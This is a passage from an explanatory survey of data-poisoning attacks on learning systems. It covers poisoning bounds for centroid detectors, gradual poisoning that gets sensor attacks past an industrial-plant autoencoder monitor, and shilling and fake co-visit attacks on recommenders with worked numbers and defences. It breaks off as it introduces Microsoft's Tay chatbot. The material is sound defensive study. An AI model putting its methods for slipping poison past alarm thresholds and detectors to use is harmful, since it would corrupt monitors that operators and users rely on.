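The same ratio appears in both results because a share v of planted data balances a share 1 − v of honest data multiplied by the quantity being bounded. Kearns and Li's theorem gives a minimum error rate for every learner in the worst case, while Kloft and Laskov's gives a maximum distance that the centre of one particular detector can move. A detector whose centre has moved by 0.053 radii might miss no attacks, or every attack of one kind, depending on where the attacks lie, so the shift does not imply an error rate of 5.3%.

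Kearns and Li also contrasted malicious errors with random ones. If labels are wrong at random, efficient algorithms can learn some kinds of rules even when the error rate approaches 50%.

### Conditions the ceiling depends on

To calculate how far an attacker could move the model, an operator must know the attacker's share of the data, which is hard to measure because planted points are designed to look legitimate. Limiting the traffic from each address or account would not help if the attacker could easily obtain more of them, as the defendants in the Hotmail case allegedly did.

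The attacker's share also has to stay low over short periods, not only on average. Suppose n = 1,000 and the attacker has 250 points to plant. Spread evenly among 4,750 legitimate points, they are 5% of the data and move the centre by about 0.05 radii. If the attacker instead waits for a quiet period and mixes them with only 250 legitimate points, the expected displacement by the end of that period is 0.22 radii. That would be enough to hide any of the 20 exploits, even though the attacker's share of all 5,000 points would still be 5%. A detector that updates quickly is more exposed to this tactic than one that waits for a full day of traffic and gives every hour a fixed weight.

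Steady legitimate data are just as important. If honest behaviour drifts, the centre follows it, and the ceiling limits only how far the attacker can push the centre beyond the honest average. Drift towards the harmful item reduces the share the attacker needs. It also makes the cap on false alarms harder to use, because a rise in false alarms may come from honest change. The safe state the operator restores may also be out of date. Real traffic can be far from steady, as it was on the Abilene backbone.

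The attacker in these proofs can only add data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) describes a stronger attacker who inspects the legitimate samples and chooses some to discard. Such an attacker could remove the points that pull a centroid detector's centre back, and the ceiling of v/(1 − v) would no longer hold.

A single centre is also a very simple model. Kloft and Laskov extended their results to detectors that first transform the data with a kernel, a function that lets a sphere in the transformed space represent a complicated region of the original space. The bounds still apply to these detectors, but the symmetry needed for the false alarm result may fail. Most other learners, including neural networks that update their weights while running, have no single centre whose distance from the honest data measures the damage, so the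 formula cannot give a safe share of poisoned data for them.

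## An industrial-plant monitor: online poisoning of a neural network

Unlike the centroid detector, a neural network has no formula for how far poisoning can move it, so researchers have had to poison one and measure the result. Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University in Israel did this with a network that monitors a water treatment plant and retrains on the plant's own sensor readings. In February 2020 they concluded that such networks are hard to poison. By December, they and a new co-author had revised the study and reported hiding most of the attacks they tried.

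### Detecting attacks by reproducing the readings

In an industrial plant, small computers called controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. An attacker who makes a sensor report a low level in a full tank can cause the controller to keep filling it until it overflows. A monitor can catch the false reading because the sensors measure related physical quantities. For example, the reported level should not fall while the flow meters show more water entering than leaving.

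The monitor in these experiments is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reproduce the original. To succeed, it has to learn the regular relations among the readings. It therefore reproduces normal readings accurately and unfamiliar ones less well. Its error at any moment is the largest gap for any sensor:

r = max |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the reading from sensor i and x̂ᵢ is the network's reproduction of it. The monitor raises an alarm if r stays above a threshold throughout a short window, so a brief spike doesn't set it off. In the later experiments, normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5 and the usual threshold was 0.2.

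Industrial plants change, and a monitor trained on old readings can become useless, so operators often retrain it on recent ones. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, lists the drift of process models among the risks to critical infrastructure.

### Staying below the alarm threshold

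The simulated operator retrains the network only on readings that caused no alarm, so a poisoned reading above the threshold would alert the operator and be excluded from retraining.

Suppose a tank is half full, the threshold is 20 percentage points, and the network outputs about 50% for any false level it receives. The attacker can safely report 35%. If retraining on these readings lowers that output to 40%, a report of 25% will also pass. This is a boiling frog attack like the one on the backbone monitor. The attacker must also avoid distorting the network so much that it raises alarms on normal readings.

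*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) assumes that the attacker controls a sensor but not the network that carries its readings, so the controller and the monitor receive the same false value. It also assumes that the attacker knows the monitor's weights and retraining schedule. The attacker controls every new reading from the hijacked sensor, whereas a spammer supplies only some of the mail that a filter learns from. Only the other sensors and the older training data remain accurate.

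### Two ways of choosing the false readings

The simpler method, interpolation, starts from normal readings and moves in a straight line towards the planned attack. Each step covers up to half the remaining distance:

next = current + rate · (target − current) / 2

If the new readings would cause an alarm, the attacker reduces the rate and tries again. Otherwise the network trains on them, and the next step starts from there. The attacker needs to know only whether a copy of the monitor would raise an alarm.

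The other method, back-gradient optimisation, uses the network's internal workings. It calculates how a small change in the poisoned readings x would alter the trained weights w, and how those weights would alter the error L on the planned attack:

change in L per change in x = (∂w/∂x)ᵀ ∇L(w)

The attacker then changes the readings in the direction that reduces L. Training doesn't store its intermediate weights, so the algorithm reconstructs them by running the training steps backwards from the final network. This method can find readings that lie off the straight line, but each round takes longer. Both methods were too slow to calculate poison in real time.

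### The first result

The plant data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data contain 51 sensor and equipment signals, recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. For each, they trained a small autoencoder on the attacked sensor and one related signal.

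The researchers could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. Most pushed a reading far beyond its normal range. In one, a water level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. When the researchers weakened the attacks, they could hide four, using at most two poisoned samples each. One of the four needed no poison, because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two more related signals blocked the other three.

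They concluded that neural networks monitoring physical systems resist poisoning better than those that classify images or malware. They were comparing their results with other researchers' work, since they had not tested any image or malware classifiers themselves.

### How the conclusion changed

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) returned to seven of the SWaT attacks, all of which falsified a tank's water level. This time the network monitored three or four signals, but the attacker still controlled only one. The researchers also varied how many consecutive readings the network processed together.

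| Readings processed together | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Poisoned samples needed | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

*The threshold was 0.1 for three of the attacks and 0.2 for the other four. Sample counts are averages over five runs.*

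At the longer lengths, interpolation could not hide the attack that lowered a reported water level by one millimetre per second until the tank overflowed. Even that attack needed only one or two poisoned samples when the threshold was 0.2.

A poisoned sample is a long stretch of readings. In tests on artificial wave signals, each sample covered two full cycles. The back-gradient method could hide a change of 0.9, almost the full normal range, if the attack began at the lowest point of the wave, because the readings then stayed mostly within that range. This took 12 to 85 samples, depending on the network, or 1.2 to 8.5 times as much data as the original training set. When the attack began at the highest point, any increase fell outside the normal range, and neither method could hide a change larger than 0.5, the most that the network's output layer allowed.

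The revised paper dropped the claim that these networks are more robust than those in other fields. It instead described "a certain inherent robustness", because many attacks required so much poisoned data that an operator might notice or the plant might change before the attack succeeded. With unlimited time, the methods could make the network accept any attack on the artificial signals that its output layer could represent.

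Neither this version nor a longer one from 2022 explains the reversal. The first study used the recorded attacks. The later ones simulated attacks by altering normal readings, because the recordings did not include the true sensor values during an attack. They also scaled the data differently and trained the network to a lower error. Any of these changes might have contributed to the reversal. The first study's evidence that extra sensors prevent poisoning looks weak, since the revised attacks succeeded against networks with just as many signals.

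### When the plant reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, because recorded data cannot react to false readings as a real plant would. The simulated plant's controllers respond to each false reading by adjusting valves, which changes the other readings. The false readings can therefore set off the monitor through a sensor the attacker never touched, or shut the plant down before the planned attack.

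The researchers trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict a shutdown. They left time for the plant to recover between poisoned samples and waited for a favourable moment to attack. With these additions, interpolation worked for all four planned attacks, using 4 to 11 samples each. In three of them, alerts fell to zero, from between 73 and 276. In the fourth, they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

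The researchers searched extensively for suitable attacks, so four successes out of four is not a typical success rate. They also dropped back-gradient optimisation because its results on this plant were too erratic. The simulated attacker needed a good model of the whole process, which may be a greater obstacle in practice than the monitor itself. The researchers thought state-sponsored attackers might have such knowledge. They did not try the attack on a working plant.

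The 2022 study also tested attackers who knew less about the monitor. On artificial signals, poison designed for a network that processed short sequences usually worked on one that processed longer sequences, but the reverse usually failed. Poison designed for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network, which detects local patterns. It reduced the convolutional network's error about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to prevent an alarm.

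### Tighter thresholds and paired monitors

Lowering the alarm threshold worked well because it forced the attacker to take smaller steps. On the SWaT recordings, Kravchik and colleagues could lower it to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Processing longer sequences also made most attacks harder but slightly weakened ordinary detection. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40.

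Their third defence ran two autoencoders in parallel, one for sequences of 2 readings and one for sequences of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected a problem. The attack still succeeded, but hiding a change of 0.5 on artificial signals took 62 samples, compared with 8 against the first autoencoder alone and 5 against the second alone.

The researchers also tried retraining on a random mixture of old and new readings, which increased the number of poisoned samples required but did not change the overall findings. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that if an attacker corrupts any of the old examples a network stores for replay, the network will keep relearning them during later updates.

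None of the three versions tried a fixed test set of recorded attacks. Checking a retrained network only on normal readings would not expose this poisoning, because the attacker designs it so that normal readings raise no alarms. Replaying a recorded attack similar to the planned one might expose the poisoning.

### Would the same limits apply elsewhere?

Kravchik and Shabtai had offered two explanations for the robustness they first observed: physical laws tie the readings together, and their network was too small to learn to accept an attack without also changing how it handled normal data. The later papers emphasised the alarm threshold and the limited range of the output layer.

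Physical links constrain an attacker who can falsify only some of the related signals. Someone who controlled every sensor on a tank could make the readings agree, and Kravchik and colleagues noted that related sensors often share a location, a supplier and security protections. On the Abilene backbone, the attacker's chaff was real traffic, so it produced consistent readings on every link it crossed. The sender of an e-mail controls all of its text, and grammar and meaning restrict that text far less than physics restricts a water level. This protection is likely to be much weaker for systems that learn from what people write.

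Poisoned data can also be hard to spot in systems that do obey physics. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes small changes to the data used to update a network that predicts movement in simulated control tasks. In one test on a walking humanoid, the paper reports a detection rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 10%, which is no better than random guessing.

A tight threshold works when normal data are regular. Water levels in a plant repeat similar cycles, so an operator can reject small deviations without losing much useful data. An equally strict filter that learned from e-mail or conversation would reject many of the new topics and phrases it was meant to learn. The threshold also depends on the first model being clean. *Kitsune* (2018), which presents an autoencoder for network traffic, warns that an intruder present during the initial training may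 escape detection.

The output layer's limit applies to any network that must reproduce a measurement within a fixed range, but it has no clear equivalent when the output is a label or a sentence. It is also doubtful that small size is a general defence, since the later attacks succeeded against small networks too. Larger networks may have more room to learn an isolated exception. Kaspersky's mail model, for instance, learned to treat one company's messages on a single date as suspect, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

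Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) removed the alarm filter in an experiment on the same water plant that Kravchik and Shabtai studied. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, they added recorded attacks to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, as could happen if someone mislabelled or tampered with a plant's archive, and trained each detector once, offline. The F1 score of an autoencoder that examined single readings fell from 0.867 to about 0.566 when the added attacks equalled 10% of the clean data. The score of another, which examined sequences of 30 readings, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 at only 1%. The plant's physical structure alone therefore did not protect these networks once the poison was in the training set.

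This suggests that much of the protection in the online experiments came from requiring the attacker to get each sample past the current monitor, so it doesn't directly contradict them. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise planted a working backdoor in learned fault detectors by poisoning 10% of the training data.

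An autoencoder is not reliably safer than an older method, either. In the water-plant experiment, principal component analysis, which chaff had defeated on Abilene, held up better than the autoencoder and lost at most 0.045 of its F1 score. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Vlajic, 2018) had found the opposite on network traffic, where an autoencoder retrained on data it had classified itself kept a steadier detection rate than principal component analysis. Neither experiment used poison designed to defeat a particular detector, so neither shows which method would better withstand an attacker who had studied it.

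## Recommender systems: fake profiles and fake visits

A recommender system, which suggests films, products or videos, has to treat almost any opinion as genuine because people's tastes differ. A film rating doesn't have to agree with other data the way a plant's water level reading has to agree with its other sensors. On many services, anyone can open an account and start supplying opinions. Researchers use the word shilling for creating fake user profiles or activity to promote or demote an item. It is usually a targeted form of poisoning, since a seller wants one product to appear in more people's recommendations, or a rival's product to appear in fewer.

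### How one fake profile changes a prediction

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on other people's choices. Lam and Riedl attacked its two common forms in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004).

The user-based form looks for neighbours, meaning users whose past ratings resemble the person's own. It predicts the person's rating of a new item as

p = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵥ(rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ wᵥ

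Here r̄ᵤ is the person's average rating, rᵥ is neighbour v's rating of the item, r̄ᵥ is that neighbour's average, and wᵥ is the correlation between the two users' ratings. Subtracting each neighbour's average adjusts for people who rate everything highly.

In this invented example, Ana has not yet seen the target film:

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target film | Correlation with Ana |
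|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Fake profile | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

Suppose the system predicts Ana's rating of the target film using only her nearest neighbour. Before the attack, her nearest neighbour is Ben, who rated the film 1.6 points below his average of 2.6. Ana's average is 3, so the system predicts that she would give the film 1.4. After the attack, the fake profile becomes her nearest neighbour. It rates the film 1.6 points above its average of 3.4, so the prediction rises to 4.6.

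The attacker didn't need to know anything about Ana. The fake ratings for films A to D are the average ratings of the three real users, rounded to whole numbers. Such a profile is moderately similar to many real profiles, because most people partly agree with the general opinion about which films are good.

The item-based form compares items instead of users. It predicts a rating from the person's own ratings of similar items:

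p = Σ sⱼrⱼ / Σ sⱼ

Here rⱼ is the person's rating of item j, and sⱼ is the similarity between item j and the target. Two films count as similar if users who rate one above their own average tend to do the same for the other. Ben's and Cleo's ratings make the target similar to films C and D, which Ana disliked, so the item-based prediction for her is about 1.5. Adding the fake profile raises it only to 2.0, because the prediction is always an average of Ana's own ratings, and a fake profile can change the similarities but not those ratings.

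### A hundred fake users on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs the film recommendation site MovieLens. They tested both methods offline on 999,799 MovieLens ratings, which 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each.

They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film. One type of fake user gave each ordinary film a random rating close to that film's average. A cruder type used the overall average of 3.6 for every film. Both gave the targets a 5 to promote them or a 1 to demote them.

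Predicted ratings matter less to an attacker than the list a user actually looks at. In half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens, users stopped within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 targets would appear in a user's top 40. With 100 fake users, the results were as follows:

| Goal | Fake ratings centred on | Method | Average change in predicted rating | Targets in top 40, before | Targets in top 40, after |
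|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | Each film's average | User-based | +1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Promote | Each film's average | Item-based | +0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Promote | Overall average | User-based | +0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| Promote | Overall average | Item-based | +0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Demote | Each film's average | User-based | −0.96 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
| Demote | Each film's average | Item-based | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
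| Demote | Overall average | User-based | −0.76 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| Demote | Overall average | Item-based | +0.09 | 0.24 | 1.0 |

Under the user-based method, about half of the target films reached the average user's top 40. Even 25 of the cruder fake users raised the number of target films in the top 40 from 0.57 to about 4.6. The system was slightly easier to manipulate overall when Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbours instead of 20, contrary to a colleague's suggestion that the method was easy to attack because it consulted so few neighbours.

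In the attack in the last row of the table, the fake users gave the target films the lowest possible rating, but the item-based system recommended those films about four times as often. Lam and Riedl were unsure why the attack backfired.

A hundred fake users were only 1.3% of all the users in the test but supplied about a quarter of the ratings, because each rated all 3,404 films, while a real user had rated 134 on average. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes similarly used a few extremely long messages. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily find these fake users by looking for people with implausibly many ratings, and expected real attacks to be subtler.

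An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen little sign of the attacks. The usual measure, mean absolute error, is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, and no attack raised it by more than 0.023 points. A large change to 22 films can have little effect on an average over thousands. Lam and Riedl still left open whether an operator using this measure would miss attacks, because researchers often treat changes of that size as significant when they compare two algorithms. Even an operator who noticed the change could not tell from it which films were under attack.

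Under the user-based method, the films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40. That makes new releases vulnerable just when a seller most wants to promote them. Lam and Riedl suggested starting each new item with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers.

Some effects of shilling may also outlast the fake accounts. Lam and Riedl describe an earlier experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction the system showed them. Honest users who see an inflated prediction may therefore add inflated ratings, and deleting the fake profiles would not remove those.

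A longtime MovieLens user was convinced that people often shilled new films on the site. Lam and Riedl searched the real ratings for signs of this and found none.

### Aiming at one audience

The item-based method's resistance depended on the attack. Bamshad Mobasher, Robin Burke and colleagues later studied a "segment" attack, which promotes an item to people who already like a certain kind of item. To promote a horror film, the attacker creates fake profiles that give top ratings to that film and to several well-known horror films, and low ratings to films of other kinds. The system then learns that the target resembles horror films. The attacker needs only a list of popular films in the genre, not rating averages.

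Suppose films A and B in the earlier table are horror films, and C and D are romances. Two fake profiles that give 5 to A, B and the target, and 1 to C and D, raise Ana's item-based prediction from 1.5 to about 4.5. Achieving the same increase with the earlier fake profile would take four copies.

The same two profiles have the opposite effect for a user who loves romances. If that user gave A to D the ratings 1, 2, 5 and 4, the prediction falls from about 4.5 to 1.5. A seller may not mind, since that user was unlikely to buy a horror film. Lam and Riedl had seen small examples in which promoting an item to some users demoted it for others, and thought this might explain the attack that backfired.

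### Detecting fake profiles

Researchers responded by looking for statistical differences between fake profiles and real ones. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, among others, calculated several statistics for each profile and trained a classifier to recognise suspicious combinations. A widely used one is the rating deviation from mean agreement:

RDMA = (1/N) Σ |rᵢ − r̄ᵢ| / nᵢ

N is the number of items in the profile, rᵢ is the profile's rating of item i, r̄ᵢ is that item's average rating, and nᵢ is the number of people who rated it. A rating adds most to the sum when it is far from the item's average and few people have rated the item. If a film averages 2, a rating of 5 adds 0.3 when ten people have rated it, but only 0.003 when a thousand have. Another statistic, the mean variance, measures how widely a profile's ratings of the non-target items vary. These ratings tend to vary too little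 in profiles that an attacker has built from averages.

Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, flagged a profile if either statistic differed significantly from that of the average user. On a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings, this caught at least 98% of the fake profiles in four standard attacks when the attacker had used the full data. But it caught only 10% in a "sampling" attack, where each fake profile copies a real user's ratings and adds a top rating for the target, so its statistics match those of a real profile. The paper doesn't report how many honest users the test would wrongly flag, so the high detection rates don't show that an operator could safely delete every flagged account.

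### What an outsider can find out

To copy real profiles, an attacker first has to obtain them. Many published attacks are designed for an attacker who has the entire table of ratings, which a company normally keeps private. Aiolli and colleagues asked what an outsider could do by crawling, which means using a program to visit the site's public pages and collect the ratings shown there.

They simulated this on seven datasets, the smallest with 35,485 ratings by 1,507 users and the largest with about 100 million ratings by 480,188 Netflix users. The attacker could visit 0.5% of the user and item pages before creating fake profiles. The fake profiles equalled 5% of the number of users, and each rated 5% of the items. The attacks targeted a nearest-neighbour recommender and succeeded for a user if the target item reached that user's top ten.

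Every attack based on crawled data failed on the larger datasets. On BookCrossing, a set of book ratings with many more items than users, no attack was effective. The attacks usually raised the target's predicted rating by about a point, but in most cases that wasn't enough to put it in the top ten. The attacks based on crawled data worked well only on the smallest dataset, from the film site FilmTrust, except when the crawler chose its pages at random.

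This is good evidence against the idea that a few fake accounts can control a large site. On the Netflix data, fake profiles equal to 5% of the users would number about 24,000. Aiolli and colleagues thought a real attacker would manage much less than 1% on a service of that size.

The results differ from Lam and Riedl's partly because the experiments were set up differently. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film, used the true averages and aimed at a top-40 list. Their targets included films with hardly any ratings, whereas Aiolli and colleagues promoted an item that was already fairly popular. Aiolli and colleagues also tested only standard attacks, so a cleverer attacker might still succeed with the same crawled data. Using crawled data did help hide the fake profiles on BookCrossing, where the detection statistics flagged at most 32% of them, compared with 100% in four of the five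 attacks when the attacker had the full data.

### A limit that tightens as users rate more items

The choice of algorithm can limit the damage even if the operator never finds the fake profiles. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved this for a class of methods they called linear. Such a method assigns a probability to every possible rating history x. If manipulators supply a fraction r of the profiles, that probability is

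P(x) = (1 − r)·H(x) + r·M(x)

where H is what the method would have learned from the honest data alone and M is what it would have learned from the manipulated data alone. P(x) can therefore never be less than (1 − r)·H(x), however cleverly the manipulators coordinate. When a user has rated n items, this one limited loss is spread over n predictions:

average distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. If users either like or dislike each item, prediction accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. With 10% of the data manipulated, a system that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time for users who had rated 21 items. If half the data were manipulated, accuracy would fall by at most about 6 percentage points for users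 who had rated 100 items.

For a given attacker's share, there was a fixed limit on how far the centroid detector could be moved. Here the limit on distortion gets stricter with every honest rating a user gives, because those ratings show which part of the data predicts that user's taste. Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee, since a fake profile can remain among a user's neighbours after honest ones have dropped out. In a test on Netflix ratings with planted profiles, distortion was far above the limit for the nearest-neighbour method and below it for two more robust methods.

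The guarantee holds only on average over all the items a user has rated. Yan and Van Roy pointed out that it does not protect any particular product, and most shilling aims at one product. The guarantee would help more against a rival trying to ruin the whole service than against a seller promoting a single book.

Later research covers attacks on newer kinds of recommender. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks on systems that represent users and items as a network. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to create fake users that mislead neural networks. Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, the notes to a 2025 podcast interview with a machine learning engineer at Walmart, reports that attackers now write fake reviews with language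 models. This reduces the work of making a profile look real. The notes also report that companies rarely publish data on the attacks they face, so outsiders can't tell how common successful shilling is.

### Two incidents at Amazon in 2002

Amazon is an exception, because two early cases became public. Lam and Riedl wrote in 2004 that the company had found at least twice that its recommenders were open to abuse.

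In 2002 Amazon's "Our Customers' Advice" feature let customers recommend one book on the page of another. A little-known author used it to promote her own book above best-sellers. Techdirt's *Customer Advice Troubles Amazon* (2002) passed on reports from an Amazon message board that the company had quietly removed the feature. The author abused a form that customers filled in directly, so the case is weak evidence about learning systems.

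In the second case, in December 2002, Amazon's automatic recommendations on the page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the television evangelist Pat Robertson, included a sex manual for gay men. The manual appeared under the heading "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". Amazon removed the link the day it learned of it. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which reproduces a report by the technology news site CNET, a spokeswoman said an investigation had found that the result did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items while shopping.

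Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* attributed the link to hackers having fun, and Yan and Van Roy later described it as manipulation. Amazon's statement fits that explanation but doesn't establish who was responsible or how many visits it took. If a small group did it, they only had to look at two pages and needed no fake accounts or ratings.

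### Fake co-visits

If people often view two items in the same session, many sites learn to recommend each item on the other's page. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, worked out how to exploit this systematically with fake visits.

Such a site keeps a graph in which each item has a number of views and each pair of items has a number of co-visits. A simple similarity score, like one YouTube used, is

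score = co-visits of X and Y / (views of X × views of Y)

Suppose the last place in video X's list of recommendations belongs to a video with 5,000 views and 50 co-visits with X. An attacker wants to replace it with a video that has 500 views and no co-visits with X. Each fake co-visit adds one to both of the target's counts, so after m of them the attacker needs

m / (500 + m) > 50 / 5,000

Six fake co-visits are enough. If the rival video had 500 co-visits with X, the attacker would need 56. Dividing by the number of views stops very popular videos from filling every list, but it also lets an attacker promote an obscure video with few fake co-visits. Yang and colleagues' model includes a minimum number of views for recommended items, which rules out the easiest targets.

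An attacker with a limited number of fake visits has to decide which items' pages to attack. Yang and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the chance that a random visitor sees the target item. The same method can demote an item by promoting others above it on the lists where it appears.

Only an insider would know all the counts, but an outsider can estimate them. The attacker creates a new item as a probe and adds fake co-visits with an existing item until the probe appears in the existing item's recommendation list. The number of fake co-visits required shows how strong the other recommendations in the list are.

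Yang and colleagues tested attacks on the live services of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for about 21 days. They inserted fake co-visits, checked the recommendation lists after two or three days, and reported that the attacks were feasible and effective.

In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) give detailed results for a similar attack on four services. For each target item, they selected an "anchor", a similar item whose page did not yet recommend the target. A program then visited both items repeatedly for a week, at random intervals and from changing internet addresses. It visited anonymously in one test, to change the recommendations shown to all visitors, and used logged-in accounts in another, to change the recommendations shown to those accounts.

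| Service | Anchors attacked anonymously | Recommendations changed for all visitors | Success rate for the logged-in accounts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 (Chinese app store) | 50 | 41 | 88% |
| Taobao (Chinese shopping site) | 50 | 15 | 44% |
| YouTube | 100 | 7 | 68% |
| Yelp (reviews of local businesses) | 50 | 0 | 4% |

*The logged-in test on the 360 store lasted two weeks.*

On YouTube, four of the seven changes happened on the first day. The seven anchors had about 76,000 views on average, compared with 2.4 million for all 100 anchors, which suggests that pages with less genuine traffic are easier to influence. Zhang and colleagues also thought YouTube might detect some fake co-visits. When they used nine accounts to like and comment on both videos in another 100 pairs, 15 of the targets appeared on the anchors' pages for everyone.

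These tests come closer to real attacks than the MovieLens simulations, because the researchers had to get past whatever defences the companies used. Unlike the spammers who targeted Gmail, the researchers had no commercial motive and kept their experiments small. Zhang and colleagues checked beforehand that each target was absent from the anchor's list, but they described no comparison group of similar, unattacked pairs. Some targets might have appeared without an attack, although that is unlikely to explain 41 out of 50.

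The last column of the table covers a weaker form of manipulation, in which fake visits in an account's history may change that account's recommendations but no one else's. An attacker can use this against a victim by adding visits to the victim's history, which researchers call profile pollution. Zhang and colleagues proposed tampering with unencrypted web pages on a public wireless network so that the victim's browser silently opens videos the attacker has chosen. They tried this only on their own accounts. On YouTube it worked much better when the account's earlier viewing history had been erased, because there was little genuine data to outweigh the fake visits. On Taobao's home page it failed completely.

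Yang and colleagues suggested defending against fake co-visits with puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, detection of suspicious visits, and counting only visits from registered users. They also suggested showing rounded view counts, such as "3500+" instead of 3,827, to make attacks harder to plan. Counting only registered users also discards data from honest anonymous visitors, and rounding gives honest visitors less information.

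### Real people acting together

Fake profiles and automated visits mislead an operator about how many people are interested in an item. But real people can also act together, as when a singer's fans agree to play a new song on the same day, each from their own account. If a thousand fans and a thousand fake profiles supply the same data, a recommender that learns only from that data will learn the same thing from both.

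Some campaigns combine real people with deception. Kuchhal and Li (2022) studied one on 123Movies, a popular free streaming site, whose visitors had to watch an unrequested YouTube video before their film would start. Because the viewers were real, defences that look for bots would find little, even though the views did not reflect what people liked. A spammer also allegedly paid real people to vote in Hotmail. *Using Co Visitation Networks* (2016) describes the same difficulty in online advertising, where both robots and the unintended actions of real users distort predictive models.

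Statistical detection is unlikely to separate an organised group from other users, because the group's members have ordinary histories. The sampling attack only imitated such histories, yet Aiolli and colleagues' test missed at least 90% of the attack's profiles. Requiring a credit card or a purchase makes fake accounts more expensive, but it doesn't stop real customers from cooperating. Yan and Van Roy warned that asking for identification would drive users away from services such as YouTube, and that ignoring page views could make recommendations worse.

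An operator can still limit how far a campaign spreads. Yan and Van Roy's bound applies to any group that supplies a fraction r of the data, whether its members are real or fake. Under a linear method, fans could influence recommendations for people who share their tastes but would, on average, have little effect on users whose long histories show different tastes. If people outside the group keep skipping a recommended song, the new data will also count against it, though only after the system has shown it to many people who didn't want it.

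Whether ratings from an organised campaign should count depends partly on the campaign's purpose. Readers supporting a neglected author and opponents trying to lower the score of a book they haven't read may produce equally sudden bursts of ratings. An operator may want to accept the supporters' ratings and discount the opponents', as it might discount the one-star ratings that 4chan users gave CNN's app. To do that, it needs a rule about acceptable behaviour and evidence of what the participants intended, and it can't get either from the ratings alone.

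## Tay: the Twitter chatbot of March 2016

Real users acting together also brought down Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. They got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The incident falls well short of proving that users can teach a learning system to misbehave, although writers often cite it as proof. Microsoft never disclosed how Tay worked, and many of the offensive tweets were text that users had told it to repeat.

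### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated the slang of a teenage American girl and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced by Snopes (2016), it drew mainly on anonymised public data, along with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you".

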